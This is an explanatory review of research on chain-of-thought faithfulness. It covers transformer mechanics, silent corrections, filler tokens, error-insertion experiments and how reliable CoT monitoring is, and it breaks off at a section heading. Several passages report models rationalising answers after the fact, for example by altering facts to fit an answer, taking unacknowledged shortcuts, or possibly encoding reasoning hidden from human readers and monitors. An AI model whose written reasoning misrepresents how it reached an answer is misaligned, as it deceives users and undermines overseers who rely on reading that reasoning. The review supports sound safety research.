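# Silent Corrections and Filler Tokens: Does Chain-of-Thought Text Track the Computation That Produces the Answer?

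## What would it mean for written reasoning to track a model's computation?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It can answer a question at once or write some reasoning text first, called a chain of thought (CoT). Models solve many multi-step problems more reliably when they write one, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write long ones. Because the text is in ordinary language and comes before the answer, people tend to read it as a record of how the model reached that answer. Users check it for mistakes, and AI companies use software to monitor it for misbehaviour.

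It is not obvious that a model's written reasoning is a record of the computation that produces its answer. The network does a huge amount of arithmetic for every word it produces, and only the word is visible. Two observations have made researchers doubt that the text is such a record. Models sometimes write a wrong step and then give the right answer without acknowledging the error. Some models also answer better when a run of meaningless symbols, such as dots, stands between the question and the answer. Understanding why these observations matter requires a rough picture of what happens inside the network.

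### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers, around ten in a small model and about a hundred in a very large one. Each layer adds what it computes to the vector. If x is the vector at one position going into a layer, the layer outputs x + a + f at that position, where a comes from its attention block and f from its feed-forward block.

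The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so information moves between positions only through attention. The network computes query, key and value vectors at each position. It compares the query at the current position only with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the corresponding values. The result is added to the current position's residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the stream at one token can therefore hold information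 about other tokens. For example, halfway through the network, the vector at the equals sign in "17 + 25 =" may mostly carry information about 42 rather than about the equals sign.

After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and during generation it yields one new token. A token with a probability of five per cent will therefore be drawn about one time in twenty, even when another token is much more likely.

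To compute each new token, the model uses the keys and values of all earlier positions. These never change, because no position depends on later ones, so the software stores them in the KV cache and adds one more set per token. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, explains that this only saves work, since discarding the cache and running the network over the whole text again would give the same result. The question and the words so far fully determine what the cache contains, so its contents are hidden only in the sense that they aren't written out in words.

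### Two routes from question to answer

A user asks a model how many pens a shop sold in total if it sold 17 on Monday, 25 on Tuesday and 38 on Wednesday. The model writes "17 + 25 = 42. 42 + 38 = 80" and answers 80. For simplicity, we assume that each number is one token. How did the 17 and the 25 affect the model's answer of 80?

Text is one route by which a model's earlier computation can affect its later computation. When the model produces the token "42", the software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass takes it as input at the bottom layer, just as it would if a person had typed it.

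The other route runs through activations, the numbers inside the network. At the position where the model writes the total, attention has access to every earlier position. It can draw directly on the 17 and the 25 in the question, and on whatever the layers computed at the positions in between, including those of the written reasoning. The residual stream at the token "42" may carry information that the token does not express, such as a first estimate of the total. Computation that is carried in the model's activations but not stated in its text is called latent computation.

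The activation route is limited because attention in any given layer can use only what earlier positions had computed before entering that layer. Early layers therefore have access only to lightly processed information, while late layers have access to heavily processed information but have few layers left in which to use it. Suppose an 80-layer model has to add 38 to an intermediate result, 42, that it does not reach until layer 60. Later positions can use the 42 only from layer 61 onwards, which leaves them twenty layers for the addition. If the model writes "42" down, the next forward pass has the number from layer 1. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for monitoring on this difference. It argues that written tokens are the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, so a long enough chain of dependent steps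 has to pass through the text, which then serves as working memory. How long the chain must be depends on serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps in which each depends on the one before.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes two paths from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). Faithful reasoning goes through the CoT (C), so the path is P → C → A, while a shortcut goes directly from P → A. This is a useful picture, but in a real transformer C includes both the words and the activations at their positions. Deleting the reasoning removes both. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt leaves the reasoning positions in place, and the activations there may already contain information from the prompt. If deleting the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on something at those positions, though not necessarily on what the words mean.

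### Four claims about the text

Someone who says that a model's reasoning is "real" could mean that the text is correct, that it affects the answer, that it is sufficient to explain the answer, or that it is informative to an observer. A text can have some of these properties without the others, and the pens example shows most of these differences.

Correctness concerns only whether the steps are true and follow from one another. A model that writes "17 + 25 = 43. 43 + 38 = 81" and answers 81 has written incorrect reasoning that may describe exactly how it reached 81. If it had instead written the correct steps and answered 80, those steps might have played no part in producing the answer, since the sum is easy and a capable model might give 80 without any written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that reasoning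 which comes before the answer need not have caused it. They use "post-hoc" for reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is settled.

Whether the text affects the answer is a causal question, so testing it requires changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes, not just reading the text. Even a text that passes this test may leave out something important. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that has to diagnose a patient from laboratory values in unfamiliar units. The model needs the CoT to convert the units, but it can then factor the patient's age into the diagnosis within a single forward pass, without mentioning age. The model could not have reached its diagnosis without the text, but a reader would not learn from the text that age had played a part.

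That text affects the answer but is not sufficient to explain it. Jia and colleagues make sufficiency precise with two quantities from information theory. The first is H(A | C), the uncertainty that remains about the answer given the CoT, which should be low. The second is I(P; A | C), the extra information that the prompt gives about the answer given the CoT, which should be close to zero. (They reserve the word "sufficiency" for the first condition and call the second "completeness".) The diagnosis example fails the second condition, since two patients of different ages could have the same written reasoning and get different diagnoses. The flawless pen sum meets both conditions even if the model never used it, so a text can also be sufficient in this sense without affecting the answer. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because any CoT that ends by stating the answer leaves no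 uncertainty about it, even if the earlier steps are nonsense. To count as an explanation, the earlier steps must also lead to the later ones.

The last claim also depends on who reads the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors if such a monitor, using the trace or response, detects it in new cases more accurately than a baseline does. The same text can therefore be informative to an expert and useless to a weaker program. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the CoT lacks the information, the CoT contains it in a form that is hard for others to understand, or the CoT states it clearly but the monitor still draws the wrong conclusion. In the last two cases, the text may still be a good account of the computation.

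Conversely, a text can be informative without reflecting the system's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that explains its outputs by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when the output is wrong. Users would do better with these explanations than without them, because the nicer-looking ones accompany the right outputs, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its decision.

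### What faithfulness asks for

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They warn that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure only plausibility. A person who could tell by looking whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

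Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call a CoT faithful only if it is procedurally sound, causally relevant and complete. By that definition, the text that leads through 43 to 81 is unfaithful because its arithmetic is wrong, even if the model used every written number to reach its answer. Soundness seems a poor test of whether text tracks computation, so only causal relevance and completeness matter here. When a model adds incorrectly and writes down that incorrect addition, the text tracks the computation quite well. If correctness were required, every ordinary mistake would count as a sign of hidden computation.

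Those two conditions are not quite enough. Lanham and colleagues raise the possibility of encoded reasoning, in which punctuation or word choice carries information that a human reader would miss. Such a text could drive the answer and determine it completely even if its plain meaning had no effect. The answer must therefore come from the content of the steps as a reader would understand them. Li and colleagues similarly require that the activations encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output.

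Written reasoning can't be a full transcript of the computation, so how complete must it be to count as faithful? Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses information and would eventually fail a strict yes-or-no standard, so they propose degrees of faithfulness instead. Bürger and colleagues want the text to name the key factors behind an answer, but concede that nobody has established which factors count as key. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission shouldn't count as unfaithfulness, since putting a distributed computation into prose always means compressing it. This is partly right, but it depends on what is omitted. A text that leaves out how the network adds 7 and 5 is only compressed, but one that leaves out a patient's age, when age changed the diagnosis, misleads the reader about what the diagnosis rested on.

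Written reasoning that doesn't fully track a model's computation may still be worth reading. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR asked whether a CoT contains enough for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than whether it always contains everything relevant.

### Two kinds of evidence

In the pens example, the model might write, "17 + 25 = 43. Adding Wednesday's 38 gives 80." Its answer of 80 is right, but 43 and 38 make 81. This is a silent correction, a wrong step followed later by a correct step or answer, with no acknowledgement of the error. Some papers call it a "restoration error" or "unfaithful recovery". If the model had added "no, that should be 42", it would have made an explicit correction, and the text would account for the total.

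Some ordinary explanations have to be ruled out first. The model may have started from 43 and then added one too few, so that the two errors cancelled. The correct 42 may also appear elsewhere in the text. If neither explanation holds, the model did not use the written 43 to compute the total, and the correct information came through activations. The text at that step is then not sufficient to explain the answer.

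That conclusion is solid but fairly narrow. It doesn't establish where the information came from. The last step may have used the 17 and the 25 in the question. Or the network may have given 42 the highest probability all along, with "43" sampled only by chance, in which case the activations that produced the wrong token still encoded 42, and later positions could use it. The conclusion also doesn't establish that anything in the network detected a mistake, or that the rest of the written text had no effect on the answer. And we can't tell from one example how often this happens.

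The other kind of evidence removes the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives 104 for 7 × 8 + 6 × 9 when it must answer immediately, but gives the correct answer, 110, when thirty dots separate the question from the answer. The dots are filler tokens, meaning they have no content relevant to the task. If the experimenter supplies the same thirty dots for every question, they carry no information about this one. (If the model chose how many to write, the number could carry information.) *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) treats this arrangement as a limit case of unfaithfulness, because a reader cannot tell from the tokens what the network computes at those positions.

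The effect has to hold over many questions to rule out chance. The dots might also act as a cue that shifts the model towards a more accurate style of answering, with no useful computation at the dots themselves. If neither chance nor cueing explains the gain, the layers must have computed something at the dot positions that the answer needed, and attention must have passed it on. That would show that a model can do useful latent computation across several tokens without relying on what those tokens mean. The dots offer only the activation route, since each one enters the bottom layer as a dot, without any intermediate result. This limits the kind of work they can support.

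Showing that a model can compute over filler tokens such as dots would not establish that it does the same while writing ordinary sentences. Ordinary text also provides token positions where the model could do this computation, but the model may still depend on its words when it has words to use. The silent correction does come from ordinary reasoning, but there the question, the written words and the activations behind them are all available at once, so it is much harder to tell which of them supplied the 80.

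## How often do models reach the right answer after an uncorrected wrong step?

Several research groups have counted wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Most wanted to know whether the models' reasoning was sound, so they did not check whether a later step contradicted the wrong one. That contradiction makes a silent correction evidence of computation outside the text. Published rates range from zero to about a half, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

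### Restoration errors

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "restoration error" in *Faith and Fate*. They studied problems that a known algorithm can solve. For each problem, they drew a computation graph in which every intermediate value is a node, with arrows from the values used to compute it. They then turned the models' written working into a second graph and compared the two. At each node, they checked whether the value was right and whether it followed from the values the model itself had written before it.

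Suppose a school orders six boxes of 24 pencils, gives 18 pencils to its teachers and shares the rest equally among nine classes. The correct values are 144 pencils in total, 126 after the teachers get theirs, and 14 for each class. A model that writes "6 × 24 = 154" has made what Dziri and colleagues call a local error, because the inputs are right but the calculation is wrong. If it then writes "154 − 18 = 136", it has made a propagation error, because the subtraction is correct but uses a wrong number. If it instead writes "154 − 18 = 126", it has made a restoration error, because the value is right but doesn't follow from 154.

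Let s(v) be the correct value at node v, ŝ(v) the value the model wrote there, and f the operation the model applied to its written inputs u₁, …, uₖ. A restoration error is a node where ŝ(v) = s(v) but f(u₁, …, uₖ) ≠ ŝ(v).

Restoration errors and silent corrections overlap but are not identical. A model that writes "6 + 24 = 144" has made a restoration error under this definition but not a silent correction, because no earlier step was wrong. The definition also applies whether or not the text acknowledges a mistake.

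Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4, prompted with a few worked examples, and a version of GPT-3 that they had trained further on written-out solutions. The three tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about which house has which owner or pet, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the list task and close to zero in multiplication. Yet in four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of correct answers came with at least one error in the working. The researchers had not trained the models on multiplications of that size.

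Different denominators probably explain why the two multiplication results seem to contradict each other. A right answer after a wrong value usually means that some node recovered, but the 82.3% covers only correct answers, while the near-zero figure is a share of all nodes, including those in failed solutions. The models mostly failed on problems unlike their training examples. If there were few correct answers, recoveries could be frequent among them and still be a tiny share of all nodes.

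Dziri and colleagues read these results as signs of memorisation. A model's original training data may have included many multiplication questions with their answers but seldom with the intermediate steps, so the model could recall the product while getting the working wrong. They offered this as a possibility and had no access to the models' activations to test it. A model that calculated the product directly from the question, ignoring its own working, would produce the same text. A model that assembled the product from partial patterns might too. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and Dziri and colleagues found that models learn regularities of this sort.

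### What else can look like a silent correction

Several other texts could reach 14 pencils despite a flaw, and someone skimming for wrong steps in correct solutions might count them all:

- "6 + 24 = 144. 144 − 18 = 126." The model has written the wrong sign. It apparently did the multiplication that the problem needs.
- "6 × 24 = 144, which is 13 dozen. 144 − 18 = 126." There are 12 dozen in 144, but the answer never uses the number of dozens.
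- "6 × 24 = 154. 154 − 28 = 126." The model has misread 18 as 28, and the two errors cancel. Each calculation after the first follows from what the model wrote, so the text could be an accurate account of how it got to 14.
- The working goes wrong and the model guesses. This is unlikely to succeed when the answer could be any whole number, but a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.
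- The model saw this problem in training and remembers that the answer is 14.
- The grader has marked a correct step as wrong, or has missed a sentence in which the model took the mistake back.

Memorisation differs from the rest of the list because the written steps don't explain the answer. The model recalls the answer instead, so memorisation is no evidence that it did any unwritten arithmetic.

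Grading mistakes matter most when silent corrections are rare. If 1% of solutions contain a silent correction, and a grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the other solutions, about half of its flags will be false.

### Wrong steps in correct solutions

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the earliest of these counts in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, a DeepMind study of training methods. They used GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school word problems, and had people check the steps in 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten models. Their "trace error rate" is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. It ranged from 3.4% for their best method to 19.8% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right. For comparison, they cite 14.0% from earlier work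 on PaLM-540B, a Google model prompted with a few examples.

These rates are rough. The 19.8% is an average over raters. It falls to 7.9% if both raters must call a step wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The researchers also drew 96 solutions for each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a scoring model, so the solutions were not typical output. Raters had to flag every incorrect statement, even if nothing later depended on it.

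Solutions that reach the correct answer contain errors much more often when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first error in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with correct final answers, they found an error in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH (secondary-school competition problems) and, at olympiad level, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The rate rose with difficulty for every model.

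The 51.8% does not measure how many answers came from somewhere other than the text, because Zheng and colleagues counted missing justifications as errors. A model might check three cases, assert that a pattern holds in general and build the rest of its solution on that assertion. An expert will rightly mark the step as wrong, but if the pattern does hold, the answer will be correct and the text may describe exactly how the model got there. The annotators also marked only the earliest error and did not record whether the model later corrected it, so some of these solutions may contain explicit corrections. About 30% of all the solutions were excluded because the experts could not agree on them.

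Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) got a cleaner count from a much simpler task in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*. They gave Llama-3-8B two whole numbers below 100,000, x and y, and asked for 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The model got 3x right 80% of the time, 2y 98% and the final sum 42%. In 1.2% of all samples, the final answer was right despite a wrong intermediate result.

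That 1.2% is a share of all samples. As a share of correct answers, it is about 2.9% (1.2 divided by 42). Between 20% and 22% of samples must have contained a wrong intermediate result, and the model still got the sum right in about 6% of those. When both intermediate results were right, it got the sum right just over half the time. This difference suggests that the model was using the numbers it had written, although numbers that make the first step difficult may also make the last one difficult.

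The largest "recovery" figure comes from *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), which examined reasoning about supplied passages, using questions that require either combining facts from several documents or drawing logical conclusions from one. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended correctly. Because this is a share of solutions that contain such a step, it corresponds to the 6% in the arithmetic experiment, not to the shares of correct answers that Uesato and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues report.

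Pham and colleagues also use "unfaithful" in a different sense. They call a step unfaithful if the supplied passages don't support it, and they say this is separate from whether the step reflects the model's own process. Suppose the passages name a film's director but not the director's birthplace, and the model supplies the birthplace from memory. That step counts as unfaithful even if the birthplace is correct and the model used it to answer. The 437 solutions were also unusual, because Pham and colleagues deliberately picked ones that three AI judges had disagreed about from a pool of 160,000. They then had people label the steps.

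| Source | Task | Rate | Out of | What counted as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Grade-school word problems | 3.4% to 19.8% | Correct answers | Any step that raters judged wrong |
| Zheng and colleagues | Grade-school to olympiad mathematics | 3.5% to 51.8% | Correct answers | A wrong or insufficiently justified step |
| Ton and colleagues | 3x + 2y | 1.2% | All samples | A wrong intermediate result |
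| Pham and colleagues | Reasoning about supplied passages | 49.5% | Solutions with an unfaithful step | A step that the passages don't support |

None of these figures is a rate of silent correction. The first two come closest to an upper limit for the models and problems they cover, since a silent correction would normally appear as a wrong step in a correct solution. These two are also hard to compare. The lowest rates in the two studies are almost identical, but one comes from a single heavily trained model whose solutions a scoring model had selected, and the other comes from a mixture of solutions from many models.

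### A direct search for silent corrections

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for silent corrections in unedited text. They gave about 23,000 problems to five non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also served as the judge. It discarded wrong answers, then separated silent corrections from two other kinds of step: those whose results the answer never used, and those whose wrong results the model openly carried forward. Finally, it rechecked each suspected silent correction separately.

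Very few remained: between 0% and 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K, between 0.44% and 2.07% on MATH, and between 0.22% and 2.14% on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues had found errors in 18.8% of correct solutions to MATH problems. The models and graders differ, so the rates aren't precisely comparable, but the gap suggests that most wrong steps in correct solutions are not silent corrections.

Some of the cases that the judge flagged are doubtful as well. Arcuschin and colleagues print five from GSM8K, and several match the look-alikes above:

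- In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o defines y as the number left in a basket and writes "y = 2 × y" where it should have written twice the 70 bananas already eaten. Two steps later it writes "y = 2 × 70 = 140". This looks like a slip of notation.
- Llama 3.3 70B remarks that a javelin thrower must stand at least one foot outside a dragon's range. The answer never uses the remark, as the judge itself notes.
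- DeepSeek V3 derives a negative price for a banana, writes that the problem must contain a mistake and continues with the positive value. That is an open acknowledgement. The final count for this model on GSM8K is zero, so a later check presumably removed the case.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro gives a muddled reason for adding one plant to a garden and arrives at 9, which is correct. The judge's comment treats 9 as wrong.

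The remaining example is the most convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to work out how much earlier Bernadette should leave than Wayne to arrive five minutes before him. Her drive takes 16 minutes and his takes four. The model first writes that she must leave nine minutes before Wayne arrives. In the next step it writes 21 minutes, and it never acknowledges that nine was wrong. From 21 it reaches the correct answer, 17. This is a silent correction. But 21 is 16 plus 5, and both numbers are already in the text, so a reader can reconstruct the calculation without assuming any elaborate hidden computation.

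Five examples from the easiest problem set may not represent the other flagged responses, most of which came from MATH. Overall, Arcuschin and colleagues nevertheless found no evidence of restoration errors beyond cases they attribute to likely dataset contamination, meaning that the test problems or their answers were in the models' training data. The problems were public before most of these models' training cutoffs, and a model that has memorized an answer can give it regardless of its written reasoning.

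Arcuschin and colleagues reasonably suspect contamination, but they have little direct evidence for it. They show that Gemini 2.0 Pro could supply a length missing from the opening of a 1997 problem from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students, and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could fill in a condition missing from a 1963 one. These models and problems differ from those in the count, and the models were recalling questions, not answers. Early trials on fresh programming-contest problems are more relevant, and they turned up no restoration errors. However, Arcuschin and colleagues caution that their judge may have missed cases, and they think it plausible that a better evaluation would find some. The low rates could therefore be overestimates or underestimates.

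### How a negative result came to stand for a positive one

Arcuschin and colleagues give this result different prominence in different versions of their paper. In one version, they discuss restoration errors in the main text. They claim "some evidence of naturally arising restoration errors" in the introduction, report none apart from likely contamination in the results section, and list them among three demonstrated forms of unfaithfulness in the conclusion. In their abstract for a 2025 workshop, they say they investigated restoration errors but not what they found. In a later version, they move the same counts to an appendix titled "Negative Results for Restoration Errors".

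Barez and colleagues, who include Arcuschin, cite the work as having "documented" silent error correction and say such errors appear frequently in multi-step mathematical problems. In their example, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13. They write that the model "internally detected and corrected the mistake". The counts don't support "frequently", since the highest is 2.14% of correct responses. As with the pen sum, a later correct value also doesn't show that the model detected an error. Barez and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues for the same phenomenon, but in that study the researchers inserted the errors.

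Arcuschin and colleagues have stronger evidence that text and computation can diverge, from a test that doesn't involve silent corrections. They asked models thousands of pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out before film B and whether film B came out before film A. With extended reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to one such question 25 times out of 25 and to its reverse 23 times out of 25, changing a release date to fit its answer. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation. Each response can look coherent on its own, so a search for contradictions within a single text would miss it.

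The measured rates vary more than the overall pattern does. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, one version reports this behaviour in 30.6% of question pairs, while the workshop abstract gives 16.3% for Sonnet 3.7. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a question might instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then actually determine the answer. They think this is unlikely to explain all of the behaviour, partly because they could predict the bias to some extent from the model's activations before it began to reason.

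### Reasoning models

Silent corrections are harder to find in the output of reasoning models. These models write at length, abandon approaches and often take back a step with a word such as "wait", so a grader has to read everything that follows a mistake before calling it uncorrected. Arcuschin and colleagues give one example, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's answer to a 1979 Putnam problem. At step 39 the model defines a set that wrongly includes one case. At step 43 it treats that case as excluded, and it never revises the definition. The mistake may again be a slip in writing the definition down.

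They found more cases of what they call unfaithful shortcuts, in which a model makes a plainly illogical move, doesn't acknowledge it and still gets the right answer. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied a summation formula to a series that has no finite sum. In a shortcut, unlike a silent correction, the later steps build on the bad step. The model may well have reached its answer by the invalid route it wrote down, so a shortcut is weaker evidence of hidden computation.

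On 215 Putnam problems, human reviewers confirmed shortcuts that the judge had flagged in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct answers, and in 5 of 114 when the model used extended reasoning. The counts were 3 of 79 for DeepSeek V3 and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Contamination is a less likely explanation here because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also took shortcuts on problems from the December 2024 exam, which took place after its stated training cutoff. Reviewers confirmed 14 of the 17 shortcuts that the judge flagged on that exam.

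The counts depend heavily on the judge. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the search with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 26 of the 114 extended-reasoning answers and 17 of R1's 172. It still found fewer shortcuts in reasoning models than in ordinary models from the same companies. In an earlier check, the original judge wrongly marked 73 of 2,817 steps as shortcuts in genuine solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems, probably because the solutions were terse.

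Counting only correct answers also hides how often bad steps lead to wrong ones. Arcuschin and colleagues took the 13 problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning off, had used a shortcut, and generated two new solutions to each. Seventeen of the 26 solutions contained a shortcut, and only five of those reached the right answer.

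## What happens when researchers put an error into the reasoning?

Silent corrections are rare in unedited text and hard to recognise, so several groups have put errors into the reasoning themselves. They change one step in a solution a model has written and see what the model does next. This gives them as many errors as they need, and they know where each one is.

### The basic experiment

Suppose a model solves the pencil problem correctly, writing "6 × 24 = 144. 144 − 18 = 126. 126 ÷ 9 = 14." The researchers change the first 144 to 154, delete everything after it, and have the model continue as though it had written 154 itself. The continuation might begin in any of these ways:

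- "154 − 18 = 136." If the final answer is then wrong too, the planted number has affected it.
- "Wait, 6 × 24 is 144." This is an explicit correction, and the text still explains the answer.
- "6 × 24 = 144. 144 − 18 = 126." This is a silent correction, but a reader can see where the 126 comes from.
- "154 − 18 = 126." This is also a silent correction, and here the text doesn't explain the 126. The model must have got the correct information through its activations.

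The last continuation may occur because the activations at the equals sign still carry the right value, 144, even though the researchers removed it from the text. The same can happen when a model samples a wrong token by chance.

A recovery therefore shows that the model can reach the right answer without the written step when that step is wrong. But in the original solution, the written 144 matched whatever value the activations carried, so the model may have used the written step, the activations, or both.

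A simpler test is to cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing steps to reach it.

### Early tests of truncation and mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran both tests in 2023 on a chat model with 175 billion parameters. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 solutions to each question, most of them three to six sentences long. In the truncation test, they cut each solution at every point from before the first sentence to after the last, and asked the model for an answer each time. In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include an error, and the original model continued from there. They judged that at least 80% of these rewrites contained a plausible mistake.

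For each test, they plotted how often the answer matched the original one against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. Their score is the area above that curve. It is 0 if the answer never changes and approaches 1 if it always does. Four of the eight tasks show the spread:

| Task | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
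| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could already answer almost every ARC Easy question without reasoning, and its answers hardly changed when researchers put an error into the reasoning. On LogiQA, its answers changed fairly often even though reasoning improved accuracy by only one percentage point, so reasoning text can affect an answer without making it better.

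In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. Researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

The mistake score was higher than the truncation score on all eight tasks. A mistake points to a wrong answer, while truncation only removes reasoning that could help. The model also wrote a new continuation after each mistake, so some answers would probably have changed even if the edited sentence had been correct.

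To study model size, Lanham and colleagues used only the simplest comparison, between a model's answers with full reasoning and with none. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on sums of two to sixteen numbers, answers changed less often in larger models and on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied.

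The measure does not fully support that conclusion. A model that is right both with and without reasoning gives the same answer each time, whether or not it used the text, so a more accurate model will tend to look less faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the same concern in its title. The models are also long out of date, although researchers still use the tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies them across languages and reports higher faithfulness in languages with fewer resources, which is consistent with models relying more on the text where they are weaker.

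### How models recover from a wrong number

When the answer doesn't change in the mistake test, the model may have corrected the mistake silently or explicitly, or the mistake may not have mattered. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) had people read the continuations to tell these cases apart. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B on four sets of school mathematics problems. For each model and set, they started with 300 problems the model had answered correctly and kept only the solutions whose reasoning was also valid.

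A program chose a number in each solution, changed it and discarded everything that followed. In the main experiments, it chose numbers that the model had just calculated. The researchers then checked each case by hand and removed those where the change couldn't affect the answer (a new step number, for example) or where the correct value had already appeared in another form (such as a word). This left 196 to 295 cases per condition.

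Three science and engineering undergraduates sorted the recoveries. The main text calls a recovery faithful if the model explicitly identifies the error, but the appendix also counts it as faithful if the model redoes the calculation or writes the correct value straight after the wrong one, even without comment. A recovery is unfaithful if the correct value appears later with no visible source, or after incoherent text. By this rule, "6 × 24 = 144. 144 − 18 = 126" is faithful and "154 − 18 = 126" is unfaithful. The unfaithful rate therefore leaves out some silent corrections and counts only those where the text fails to explain the answer.

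In the first experiment, Yee and colleagues added either 1 or 101 to the chosen number. These are the results on GSM8K, as shares of all continuations:

| Model | Error | Faithful recovery | Unfaithful recovery | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 51% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 3% | 65% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 3% | 29% | 68% |
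| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 7% | 72% | 21% |

All three models recovered more often from the large error. GPT-4 made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones, while the other two models' additional recoveries were mostly unfaithful.

The second experiment made errors seem more likely. Replacing ten non-numerical characters earlier in the text with random ones raised GPT-4's faithful recoveries on GSM8K from 52% to 69% and cut its unfaithful ones from 27% to 14%. The same typos raised Claude's unfaithful recoveries from 66% to 97%. Asking the models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes" had a more uniform effect. Claude's faithful recoveries rose from 3% to 16% and its unfaithful ones fell from 66% to 61%. The other two models also made more faithful recoveries and fewer unfaithful ones on GSM8K, but GPT-4's unfaithful recoveries rose slightly on two of the other problem sets.

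The third experiment, on GPT-4 alone, varied how much the surrounding text supported the correct value. GPT-4 recovered most often from miscopied numbers. In one problem, each acre of a farm produces 5 tons of grapes, and the researchers had changed the 5 to a 7 in the reasoning. GPT-4 continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre". On GSM8K it recovered from 95% of these errors, from 79% of errors in a newly calculated value, and from 26% when the researchers planted the wrong value twice. In that last condition, faithful recoveries fell steeply on every problem set. Unfaithful recoveries fell on two sets but rose on the others, from 23% to 36% on ASDiv and from 21% to 41% on SVAMP.

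### One mechanism or two?

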